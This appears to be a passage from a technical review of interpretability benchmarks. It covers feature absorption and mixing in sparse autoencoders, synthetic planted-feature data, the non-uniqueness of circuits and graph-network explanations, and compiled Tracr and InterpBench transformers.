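To look for mixing in real models, Chanin and colleagues took SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, added 64 latents to each and continued training, both with the new latents and in a copy without them. If the old latents had contained parts of features that the new ones now represented, they should have shifted along the new latents' directions. In every SAE tested, from 128 latents to 65,536, the old latents shifted more along those directions than along random ones, and the shift was much larger in the narrow SAEs. In one case, the new latent represented links to stylesheets in web pages, and the existing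 latent that lost the largest component along its direction represented the more general "rel" attribute, which such links use.

Random directions are a fairly weak control because new latents point along directions that are common in the activations, and old latents might shift more along those directions for other reasons. The dependence on width is harder to attribute to other causes, because the theory predicts it.

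### How SynthSAEBench generates activations

SynthSAEBench, the large planted-feature benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, generates each activation as follows.

1. It starts with 16,384 random directions of length 1 in 768 dimensions, which a short optimization has pushed slightly apart. On average, a direction's largest overlap with any other is about 0.15.

2. Each feature i has a firing probability pᵢ. The probabilities fall from 0.4 for the most common feature to 0.0005 for the rarest, following a power law.

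3. For each sample, the generator draws one Gaussian number per feature, with weak correlations between them, and switches on every feature whose number exceeds its threshold. A feature with probability 0.02 has a threshold of 2.05, because a standard Gaussian number exceeds 2.05 in 2 per cent of draws.

4. Each active feature gets a strength, typically between 4 and 5.

5. The generator then applies a hierarchy. There are 128 trees, each with one root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, and together they contain 10,880 features. A feature stays on only if its parent is on. If several children of the same parent are on, one of them wins at random and the others switch off. A child's strength also increases with its parent's.

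6. Finally, it multiplies each direction by the strength of its feature, adds the results together, and adds a small constant vector.

Each sample has 34 active features on average. The hierarchy would make child features much rarer than intended, so the generator raises their initial probabilities. If a parent has probability 0.2 and its child should have 0.02, the child's initial probability is set to 0.1, because the child can be active only when its parent is, which is one time in five. A further correction accounts for competition between siblings.

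With the published settings, the Gaussian correlation between a typical pair of features is only about 0.05 in size, and is as likely to be negative as positive. Most of the strong dependence therefore comes from the hierarchy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suspect that the hierarchy and the overlap between directions outweigh the effect of these correlations.

### Better reconstruction, worse features

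Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs with 4,096 latents each on 200 million samples, at several levels of sparsity. The best scores came from Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of latents. The first 128 latents have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first 512, the first 2,048 and finally all 4,096. This encourages general features to occupy the earliest latents. Matryoshka SAEs had the highest MCC and reached an F1 of about 0.88, despite poor explained variance. (Korznikov and colleagues, using other settings and another recovery score, ranked them last of four designs on the same benchmark.)

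The supervised classifiers' F1 of 0.974 is an average over the 4,096 most frequent features, and the comparison with SAEs somewhat favours the classifiers. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose each classifier's threshold to maximize its F1 on validation data, but counted an SAE latent as active whenever it was above zero. Tuning the SAE thresholds too might remove some weak false activations and narrow the gap. They also scored each latent against its best-matching feature, so the SAE and classifier averages may not cover the same features.

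The clearest new result is that matching-pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction of the five designs but poor MCC and F1. The other designs choose all their active latents at once, while a matching-pursuit SAE chooses the latent closest to the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions to change how much the planted directions overlapped. With more overlap, the other designs explained less variance. Matching pursuit explained more, even though its MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that its flexible encoder uses accidental overlaps between features to reduce reconstruction error without learning the features themselves.

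### How far the lower-bound argument reaches

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use their lower-bound test to argue that nonlinear features, a common explanation for SAE failures on language models, cannot be the only problem. SAEs also make mistakes on SynthSAEBench's linear features.

They also argue that the benchmark's results carry over to language models, because they reproduce several patterns already known in those models. These include the strong feature scores and poor reconstruction of Matryoshka SAEs, the opposite pattern for matching pursuit, and the advantage of supervised classifiers. This is useful evidence that the generator is not wildly unrealistic. But quite different data could produce the same patterns, and agreement on known results gives only limited assurance about new ones.

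Besides the shortage of latents, overlap between feature directions could make the benchmark harder than a real model, which would weaken the lower-bound argument. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the benchmark's directions overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. They consider this a reasonable baseline, but nobody knows the true number of features. They also calculate that even trillions of features would overlap less in a modern language model with many more dimensions. The benchmark's directions are also random, so they lack the arrangement that Prieto and colleagues found, in which related features reinforce one another. A real model could be easier for an SAE in either respect, but harder in others.

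Chanin and Garriga-Alonso state most of these limits themselves. They acknowledge that some real features may not be linear, that their benchmark simplifies correlations and hierarchy, and that they do not know how to set the number of features or the amount of overlap. They also warn of "unknown unknowns" and recommend using the benchmark alongside tests on language models.

### An untested advantage for Matryoshka SAEs

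The generator assigns features to the hierarchy in order of frequency, with the most frequent at the top. This may favour Matryoshka SAEs, though nobody appears to have tested it. Within a tree, a parent has to be at least as frequent as its child, because the child never occurs without it. But a general feature in one tree can be less frequent than a specific feature in another. In ordinary text, "fungus" is probably less common than "dog", although "fungus" is a much broader category and "dog" is just one kind of animal.

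If the generator fills all the trees together, level by level, the 128 most frequent features are the 128 roots, the next 512 are their children, and the 2,048 after that are their grandchildren. The first group in the Matryoshka SAE has 128 latents, as many as there are roots. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* assumes that SAEs of this width learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. If a Matryoshka SAE learned them in exact order of frequency, every parent would fall in an earlier group than its children. Nested training should help most in this arrangement, because the SAE has to learn the parent before it has latents for the children.

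This is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, since Matryoshka SAEs also do well on SAEBench, a set of tests on real language models. They kept their lead on a version of SynthSAEBench with a deeper hierarchy, but that version also had 128 roots, and its description mentions no change in how features are assigned.

Reassigning frequencies across trees would test the idea. The experimenter would keep the same list of probabilities but give some trees mostly common features and others mostly rare ones, then sort each tree so that no child is more frequent than its parent. Rare parents and their children would then often fall in the same Matryoshka group. Assigning the probabilities at random would change too little, because every root would still be the most frequent of 85 features. Competition between siblings would change the actual firing rates, so the experimenter would need to measure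 these and restore the average of 34 active features before retraining. If the Matryoshka SAE's lead over BatchTopK then shrank, especially on the rare trees, part of its original score came from how the generator ordered the features.

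## When several decompositions fit the planted data equally well

In SynthSAEBench, many features occur only together with a parent. The sparsest description of such data may not use the features that the experimenter planted, so a method can find that description and still score badly. Besides error, a mismatch with the planted answer can have three explanations. The method may have returned the same features in a different order or on a different scale, which is harmless. It may have found a different decomposition that accounts for the data just as well. Or, if the testbed contains a trained network, the network may never have used the planted answer, so a correct description of the network would look wrong.

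### Order and scale

Shuffling the latents of an SAE rearranges its weight matrices but leaves every reconstruction the same. Doubling the weights that activate a latent and halving the length of its decoder direction also leaves the output unchanged, because ReLU(2x) = 2 ReLU(x). Without some restriction on scale, training could lower the sparsity penalty just by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, note that the standard recipe prevents this by fixing the length of each decoder direction at 1.

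The usual scores already allow for both freedoms. Cosine similarity ignores length, and the one-to-one pairing in the MCC takes care of order.

### Feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) described a more serious ambiguity. Suppose a parent feature occurs on 40 per cent of inputs and a child feature on 10 per cent, always with its parent, as the word "short" always starts with S. Their directions p and c are orthogonal unit vectors, and each feature has strength 1 when present. The planted dictionary is {p, c}, but {p, p + c} also reconstructs every input exactly.

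| Input | Probability | Active latents with {p, c} | Active latents with {p, p + c} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.4 |

An SAE can easily implement the second dictionary. For an activation a, its first latent computes ReLU((p − c)·a), which is 1 for the parent alone and 0 when the child is also present. Its second latent, the child's, computes ReLU(c·a) and has absorbed the parent's direction.

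A penalty on total activity also favours absorption. If the direction p + c has to have length 1, its latent needs an activation of 1.41, so the average total is 0.3 + 0.14 = 0.44, compared with 0.5 for the planted dictionary. A sparsity objective therefore prefers the "wrong" answer even though the SAE has a latent for every feature. (The mixing in narrow SAEs, by contrast, comes from a shortage of latents.)

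Scored against the planted features, the absorbing dictionary has an MCC of 0.85, and its parent latent has a recall of 0.75. But a generator with two mutually exclusive features, one along p on 30 per cent of inputs and one along p + c on 10 per cent, would produce exactly the same activations, so the data give no reason to prefer the planted features. If an experimenter had used that generator instead, the absorbing dictionary would score perfectly and {p, c} would score lower.

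Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect by training SAEs with four latents on four orthogonal features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. They then made one feature occur only when another did, keeping its overall frequency at 5 per cent. The SAE learned the absorbing pattern for that pair and still recovered the two independent features perfectly.

Absorption became partial when the parent's strength varied, because a single fixed direction could no longer reproduce both features exactly. With both features at strength 1, the parent's latent activated at 0.22 instead of 1, and when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75, it did not activate at all. Partial absorption also appeared when the child occurred without its parent 5 per cent of the time, so absorption does not require a strict hierarchy.

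In Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found an SAE latent that seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It did not activate on the token "short", but another latent specific to that word did. They also used a supervised classifier to find a "starts with S" direction. The second latent's cosine similarity with this direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

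They then tested whether the model used this contribution. Removing the "short" latent reduced the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent. Once they took the "starts with S" component out of the latent's direction, removing the latent had little effect. The model was evidently using the general property on this word, even though the latent that appeared to represent that property did not activate.

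They found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, several hundred in all, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where none of the main latents activate and one other latent clearly dominates.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Locatello and colleagues' theorem shows that independent continuous factors have no unique decomposition without further assumptions. Sparsity can supply the missing assumption. A theorem by Aharon and colleagues, one of several that *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) reviews, covers noise-free data in which each sample combines at most k directions. It guarantees that only one dictionary fits, apart from order and scale, under three conditions:

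- Any 2k of the directions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. Otherwise two different sets of k features could produce the same activation.
- Every possible set of k features occurs, in at least k + 1 samples each.
- The strengths vary enough that samples do not line up by accident. For example, k + 1 samples of the same set must span all k of its dimensions, and samples from different sets must not fit into k dimensions together.

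The parent and child violate the second condition, because the child never occurs in a set without its parent. If their strengths are fixed, they also violate the third, because every sample containing both lies on a single line. The problem is even worse when two features always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no unsupervised reconstruction objective can then reliably separate them without additional assumptions.

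In Elhage and colleagues' network with five features in two dimensions, the first condition allows only one active feature at a time. When each feature is absent nine times in ten, about 8 per cent of inputs violate this condition because they have two or more active features. These violations matter little for the known answer, which comes from the network's weights, but they could matter for an SAE that is given only the activations.

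SynthSAEBench easily satisfies the first condition on a typical sample, with 34 active features and random directions in 768 dimensions. It cannot satisfy the second, because there are about 10¹⁰⁵ ways to choose 34 features from 16,384 and training uses only 200 million samples. This does not by itself rule out recovery, since the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Other results reviewed in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* show that about r log r samples are enough to recover r directions when features occur at random and at most about √r are active. For 768 directions, that is roughly 5,000 samples, ignoring constants. But those results, like the newer ones described in *BLISS* (2026), are for dictionaries with no more directions than dimensions, and planted-feature benchmarks usually have many more directions than that.

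The hierarchy is a bigger obstacle. In SynthSAEBench, 10,752 features, about two thirds of the total, have a parent and never occur without it. Their strengths vary, which gives an SAE some information about the planted directions. But a child's strength also rises with its parent's, which makes their ratio steadier and an absorbing latent more accurate. An SAE may therefore lose points on this benchmark for a description that is sparser and almost as accurate. Matryoshka SAEs may also score well partly because their nested training favours separate latents for general features, which the experimenter prefers too.

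Benchmarks with independent features avoid this problem because each feature occurs in many combinations. If a method fails to recover the planted directions, these benchmarks make it easiest to tell that the method is at fault, but they are also the least like language models.

### Different seeds and different sizes

If a method has found the only good decomposition, training it again from a different random starting point should give the same result. Researchers can check this on a real model without knowing the true decomposition. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched the latents of each pair one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and called a latent shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

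By this definition, two SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only about 30 per cent of their latents. SAEs with about 32,000 latents trained on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, shared 42 per cent. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents appeared in no other run. Many of these had clear interpretations, so a single run probably misses many meaningful directions.

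Overlap rose with longer training and fell with more latents. ReLU SAEs with the basic penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies had found over 90 per cent overlap for smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2.

These results do not prove that language models lack a unique set of features. The SAE objective has many local optima, as Paulo and Belrose point out, so training can stop at different solutions even if one is best. Longer training helps, which suggests that some of the disagreement comes from incomplete optimization. TopK recovered nearly all the features in Korznikov and colleagues' equal-frequency data, so two equally successful runs on that data would have to agree almost completely. Comparing seeds on a testbed as well as on a real model would show whether the method is unstable even where a good answer exists.

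Agreement between seeds doesn't prove that a decomposition is correct either. In the parent and child example, the absorbing dictionary has the lower loss, so successful runs would converge on it. Stability can show that one decomposition scores clearly better on the objective, but not that it matches the features a network uses.

The decomposition an SAE learns also depends on how many latents it has. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into simpler ones). Its example is a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can use one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active on every object. An SAE with nine can use one for each combination, such as "blue square". Both reconstruct the objects exactly, but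 a sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations because only one latent is active on each object. A benchmark that gives the SAE exactly as many latents as there are planted features, as Marks and colleagues' did, cannot show how the decomposition changes with the number of latents.

To see whether real SAEs do something similar, Leask and colleagues moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. Latents unlike any in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, which shows that the smaller SAE was incomplete. Other latents carried much the same information as latents already in the smaller SAE, and some resembled several of those at once.

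Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. A latent for "Einstein" split into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others, so latents in large dictionaries are often not atomic. But the second SAE is subject to the same ambiguities as the first, which weakens this evidence. A direction can split neatly into simpler ones even if the network uses it as a single unit. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and they recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

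### Many circuits in one small network

The same difficulty arises with circuits, and in a very small network researchers can count the alternatives. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Several algorithms compute XOR. One computes "a or b" and "a and b", then checks that the first is true and the second false. Another computes "a but not b" and "b but not a", then checks whether either is true.

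They first tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network and running what remained, and 85 circuits reproduced XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate consistent with its activations, and found an average of about 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could hold their intermediate values. To test each placement of a value in neurons, they replaced the activations that supposedly held it with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 placements that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

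These totals overstate the number of distinct explanations. For instance, if a circuit's output stays correct after an unnecessary connection is added, the enumeration counts the larger circuit separately. XOR also has only four distinct inputs, so a circuit has few chances to fail. But if even two incompatible algorithms pass a strict causal test, the test does not identify a unique explanation.

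The problem was worse in wider networks. When Méloux and colleagues increased the width from two neurons per layer to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. In a bigger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't establish what happens in language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear there should explain why.

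A benchmark that plants one circuit and scores methods by their overlap with it counts every other valid circuit as a mistake. This may be less of a problem in compiled transformers, since most of their weights are zero, which leaves less room for alternatives. When a method returns a different circuit, researchers could test directly whether it reproduces the network's behaviour as well as the planted one does.

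### Networks that ignore the planted answer

In a planted-feature benchmark, the activations contain the planted features by construction. A trained network's activations may not contain them, because the network learns from labels and may find another way to produce the labels. The compressed-computation network, for example, fitted an accidental term in its labels. Researchers who explain graph neural networks have encountered this problem many times.

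A graph neural network takes a set of nodes joined by edges and repeatedly updates each node using information from its neighbours. An explainer marks the nodes or edges responsible for a prediction. To test one, researchers attach a small pattern, or motif, to a larger random graph and let the motif determine the label. They train a network to predict the labels and score the explainer by how well it picks out the motif. A popular motif is a five-node "house", a square with a triangle on top.

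Faber and colleagues (2021) criticized this procedure in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarizes several of their objections. Suppose motif A marks class 0 and motif B marks class 1. A network can predict class 0 by default and detect only B, so a faithful explainer need not mark A. A network may also need only part of a motif. Sometimes a trivial explanation, such as the nearest neighbours of a node, matches the motif well without revealing anything about the network.

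*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) found that a network can use only part of the motif in a standard dataset where the motifs are houses. For nodes at the "shoulder" of a house, the triangle or the square alone led to the correct prediction almost as reliably as the whole house. An explainer that returned just the triangle would lose points for leaving out edges that the network did not need.

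Several decompositions can fit the planted data equally well even when the network is highly accurate. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) examined a network with 99.6 per cent accuracy and found that it was also likely to assign several other shapes to the class defined by one planted motif. Those shapes had the features the network relied on, but belonged to a different class.

In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) found a complete alternative solution for three of four common datasets. In one of them, every graph contains either a house or a ring of five nodes. A house has one more edge than the ring, so the average number of edges per node (counting each edge at both ends) is 2.08 in graphs with a house and exactly 2 in graphs with a ring. A network can classify every graph correctly from this average without recognizing either shape.

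Fontanesi and colleagues trained three types of network on this dataset, and all reached perfect accuracy. They scored the explanations against both the planted motif and the alternative answer, the best-connected nodes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the explainer was integrated gradients, the explanations for one network scored 1.0 against the motif and 0.41 against the alternative. The explanations for another network scored 0.78 against the motif and 1.0 against the alternative. Someone who knew only the planted motif would conclude that the explainer had partly failed on the second network, when it had probably described that network correctly.

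A weakness of the argument is that it relies on explainers to find out what the networks use, when the benchmark is supposed to test whether explainers are reliable. The third network's explanations matched both answers fairly well (0.89 and 0.96), so its strategy is unclear. A more direct test would be to add an edge to a graph with a ring, without creating a house. A network that uses the average should then change its answer.

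In *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, Rahnama (2023) names the general difficulty: when an explanation scores badly, most evaluation methods cannot show whether the fault lies with the explanation or the model.

### Better scores and their costs

If the experimenter can list the equally valid answers, an explanation that matches any of them can get full credit. *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach in GraphXAI, a library of datasets and scores for explainers. For each valid explanation, it divides the number of elements shared with the returned explanation by the number that appear in either, then keeps the highest value. If {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} are both valid, an explainer that returns {4, 5, 6} scores 1. Returning all six elements lowers the score to 0.5.

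Accepting every valid answer requires a complete list of them, and does not show which one a particular network uses. An explainer could get full marks for reporting a motif that the network ignores. For SAEs, the list would have to include absorbing directions such as p + c. A very broad definition of equivalence would also make the test useless. For example, if a score accepted any invertible linear mixture of the planted features, a dictionary that had separated none of them could pass.

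Enumerating the alternatives gives the strongest evidence about uniqueness but quickly becomes impossible. Even with five neurons per layer, Méloux and colleagues had to restrict their search to the sparser circuits. Himmelhuber and colleagues propose a less demanding version for graphs, in which the experimenter tries several candidate motifs on the trained network and treats as correct the one that best preserves the network's predictions. The search has to be repeated for every network, and it can find only motifs that someone thought to include. Running several seeds takes even less work. A single good alternative shows that the answer is not unique, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it is.

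Scoring by causal effect requires no list of acceptable decompositions. The experimenter removes or isolates the components in an explanation, as in the usual tests of a proposed circuit, and can do the same with the planted answer. *GInX-Eval* (2023) does something similar when it scores the planted motif as if an explainer had returned it, alongside a random answer and an inverted one. If removing the planted motif barely affects the network, the motif is a poor standard for judging explainers.

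Causal scores also have limits. When a graph contains two motifs and either is sufficient for the label, removing one changes nothing, so the test wrongly makes both look irrelevant. Chanin and colleagues could not measure absorption beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B because by then the model had moved the first-letter information to another token. Causal tests cannot be run on planted-feature benchmarks, which contain no network whose behaviour could change. All 159 perfect placements in the XOR network passed a causal test, so such tests can reject bad explanations but may not identify a single good one.

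Planted answers can still be useful for ranking methods. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) compared scores based on planted motifs with scores based on necessity and sufficiency, and found a strong positive correlation on three datasets, including the one where Himmelhuber and colleagues found that part of the house motif was enough. An imperfect standard can therefore rank methods roughly correctly, at least when they are all tested on the same network and marked down for the same reason.

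### In defence of the planted answer

A supporter of planted answers can reply that a useful method should recover the generator's causal variables, which the experimenter controls, and not just fit the data. On this view, absorption is a real failure even though it makes the description sparser. Someone who uses a latent to detect deception needs it to activate whenever deception is present, and a gap in its recall is dangerous no matter how efficient the code is. The "short" experiment supports this view, since the model used the general property on a word where the general latent did not activate.

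The two dictionaries also behave differently outside the original data. Suppose an experimenter switches the parent off and leaves the child on, so the activation is just c. The planted dictionary reconstructs it exactly. The absorbing SAE activates its second latent and returns p + c, with a squared error of 1. If such inputs can occur, or if someone wants to predict the effect of changing one variable at a time, the planted dictionary is better regardless of the experimenter's taste.

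This defence works only if the intervention makes sense. Nobody can produce a golden retriever that is not a dog, so for such pairs "dog, but not a golden retriever" and "golden retriever" may be good units. Méloux and colleagues discuss a more pragmatic position, that several incompatible explanations are acceptable if each one lets us predict and control the network's behaviour. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that make the same predictions from different starting points.

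A fair test of recovering causal variables also has to give the method enough information to find them, such as data from interventions, some labels, or a stated assumption about the hierarchy. A planted-feature benchmark could at least measure the difference between decompositions by training SAEs on hierarchical data and then switching the hierarchy off for part of the evaluation. Absorbing latents would then produce measurable errors on child features that appear without their parents, and the benchmark would no longer penalize a method merely for describing the same data differently.

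## What compiled and toy networks leave out

Compiled transformers can test whether a method can work out how a network reaches its output, which planted-feature benchmarks cannot do. But a compiler adds only what the program needs, while training adds a lot of structure that may be unrelated to the task under study.

### From three lines of code to a transformer

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each token separately, which is the job of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. A select-and-aggregate operation chooses some tokens for each position and averages a value over them, which is the job of an attention head. The program for the running fraction of "x" has three lines:

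```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The program sets a flag to 1 wherever the token is "x". At each position, it then averages the flag over that position and all earlier ones.

As Lindner and colleagues describe, the compiler turns the program into a graph and lists the values each variable can take. It then translates each operation separately. The comparison with "x" becomes an MLP that works as a lookup table. The selection and the average become one attention head. Its query and key weights encode which positions to select, and its value and output weights copy the averaged flag into the coordinate for the answer. The compiler then places these blocks in layers so that each runs after its inputs are ready. The architecture alternates attention and MLP layers and has to start with attention, so the finished model has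 four layers, and the first and last do nothing.

For the input x, a, c, x, the MLP writes the flags 1, 0, 0, 1. At the third position, the head gives a score of 1 to each of the first three tokens and 0 to the last. It multiplies these scores by 100 before the softmax, which turns them into weights that add up to 1. The first three tokens therefore each get a third of the attention, and the last gets practically none. The head then writes the average of the first three flags, 1, 0 and 0, which is 1/3.

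The variables keep their separate coordinates in every layer, even if the program uses them only once. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) traces this to RASP's categorical variables and all-or-nothing attention. RASP also cannot express components that only make some next tokens more or less likely. Lindner and colleagues say such components are common in the circuits of real language models.

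The compiler's style is so regular that another network can learn to reverse the compilation. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model on pairs of programs and compiled weights. It reproduced more than 30 per cent of the test programs exactly, and more than 70 per cent of its outputs were functionally equivalent to the original program. The decompiler can rely on the compiler's conventions, so its success is not evidence that it could decompile a trained network.

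Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the activations into fewer dimensions, with all other weights frozen. The running-fraction model worked almost as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. At 8 dimensions, the compression had discarded the coordinates for irrelevant tokens and let those for positions overlap. A compressed sorting model still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. It seemed to encode each token's target position as a single number, where the compiled model used a separate coordinate for each position, so the program no longer described the network exactly.

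### What training adds

Most trained transformers normalize activations before a layer receives them, typically by dividing by a measure of their size. Tracr leaves this step out. Suppose two components write 3 and 4 to separate coordinates, and normalization divides by the length of the resulting vector, which is 5. The next layer receives 0.6 and 0.8. If a researcher removes the component that wrote 3, the length falls to 4 and the next layer receives 0 and 1. The other component now appears to contribute 25 per cent more, although its output hasn't changed. Methods that add up contributions as if they were independent will miss this.

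Many language models also have very large activations in a few dimensions, often on the first token. These activations vary little from one text to another, but they can dominate the scores of a method that compares sizes. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tested one such method, information flow routes (IFR), alongside other ways to find circuits. IFR scores a component by how much removing its output would reduce the sum of absolute values in a later component's input. If two components write (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), each gets half the importance. If a third then writes (0, 0, 100), it gets 98 per cent, even if the next layer ignores that coordinate.

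IFR did fail on some language models. Mueller and colleagues scored circuits for the name-completion task by how far their behaviour differed from the full model's, averaged over circuit sizes, so 0 is best. IFR scored worse than random circuits on Gemma-2 (0.75 against 0.69) and Llama-3.1 (0.83 against 0.74), and only slightly better on Qwen-2.5 (0.69 against 0.72). On GPT-2 Small it clearly beat them (0.42 against 0.75). The experiment did not isolate the cause, so large activations are only one possible explanation.

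An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives much of a head's attention but contributes little to its output. Attention weights must sum to 1, so a head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. Tracr builds in a simple version of this by letting a head default to a start token when it selects nothing else, and Lindner and colleagues note that real models sometimes behave similarly. Sinks mislead anyone who treats attention as a measure of importance. If a head gives 90 per cent of its attention to a token whose value vector has length 0.01, and 10 per cent to one whose vector has length 1, the second token contributes about eleven times as much as the first.

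Latents that are active on most or all inputs, which Sun and colleagues linked to real structure in the activations, are a problem for SAEs that allow a fixed number of active latents. If an SAE may use 20 latents per input and 5 are always active, only 15 remain to distinguish one input from another. Tracr has a coordinate that is always 1, but an SAE's constant term can represent it because it never varies. In SynthSAEBench, even the most common feature is active on only about 40 per cent of samples.

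Overlapping features also create connections that serve no purpose, which Olah and colleagues (2025) call interference weights. Suppose a layer connects feature A to an output with weight 1, and feature C has an overlap of 0.1 with A. The same weights then connect C to that output with weight 0.1. A researcher who reads circuits directly from weights would find many such connections. Features in a Tracr model don't overlap, so this problem cannot arise. The mixing matrix in the compressed-computation network also came from overlapping features, and it led researchers to misjudge what the network was computing.

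Finally, when a researcher removes one component, others sometimes take over part of its work, which is called backup behaviour or self-repair. Suppose two components each write 1, and the output is their sum, capped at 1. Removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* points out that a single importance score per connection does not show such interactions.

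Redundancy may explain Gupta and colleagues' result on GPT-2 Small. They replaced the output of one component at a time with its output on another input. This changed the model's answer only 1.4 per cent of the time for the median component in the published name-completion circuit, and 0.8 per cent of the time for the median component outside it. Some components outside the circuit had more effect than some inside it.

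### Training a network to follow a known circuit

To build the 86 InterpBench networks, Gupta and colleagues assign each component of the compiled model to a component of a new transformer. The new transformer has up to four attention heads per layer, but Tracr usually needs one or two, so some heads have no assigned role.

They call their method strict interchange intervention training (SIIT). It relies on swapping activations between inputs. Take the inputs x, a, c, x and a, a, x, x, whose flags are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 1, 1. If the compiled model runs on the first input but receives the flags from the second, it returns 0, 0, 1/3, 1/2. Training combines three losses:

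- The behaviour loss requires the correct output when nothing is swapped, here 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.
- The interchange loss requires the new network to respond to a swap as the compiled model does. If its flag component receives the activation from the second input, it should also return 0, 0, 1/3, 1/2.
- The strictness loss requires the output to stay correct when a component without an assigned role receives its activation from another input.

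An earlier version of the method lacked the strictness loss. When Gupta and colleagues trained networks that way, components outside the planted circuit often affected the output, so the circuit was not the whole mechanism. They trained the 16 networks for their main evaluation with the strictness loss, until both types of swap gave the right output every time on validation data.

A test of realism compared weight histograms for one matrix in networks that compute the running fraction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from an ordinarily trained network, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 6.87 for the Tracr model and 0.16 for the SIIT model. This is a large improvement, but a histogram ignores how the weights are arranged. Shuffling the matrix's entries would destroy the computation without changing the histogram.

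Gupta and colleagues also tested whether a circuit-discovery method, ACDC, behaves similarly on SIIT networks, Tracr models and ordinarily trained networks. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a threshold. They ran it at many thresholds, replaced every rejected component's output with its average, and recorded the remaining accuracy. Over five tasks, the accuracies of SIIT networks correlated with those of ordinarily trained networks at 0.80 on average, compared with 0.57 for Tracr models. But the ordinarily trained networks were small transformers trained on the same simple tasks, so the comparison does not show that ACDC would behave this way on a language model. It also covers only one method.

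They then used the 16 networks to compare five methods:

- ACDC.
- Subnetwork probing on components, which learns a mask that keeps as few components as possible while preserving the behaviour.
- Subnetwork probing on connections.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate how the output would change if a connection carried its value from another input.
- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages gradients at several points between the two inputs.

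The score was the AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random connection in the circuit above a random one outside it. ACDC was significantly better than every method except EAP-IG, and plain EAP was clearly the worst. An earlier comparison on circuits worked out by hand found little difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing.

### A new regularity

SIIT removes Tracr's most obvious peculiarities but introduces some of its own. The most pronounced is the clear boundary between the circuit and the rest of the network. In InterpBench's name-completion network, swapping the activations of the median circuit component changed the answer 99 per cent of the time, against 1.4 per cent in GPT-2 Small. Some of that difference arises because each role in the InterpBench circuit belongs to a whole layer. Components outside the circuit had almost no effect. For 69 networks added later, Gupta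 and colleagues changed the training to swap about half of the outside components at once, to discourage backup behaviour. The training therefore suppresses a complication that makes real circuits hard to find.

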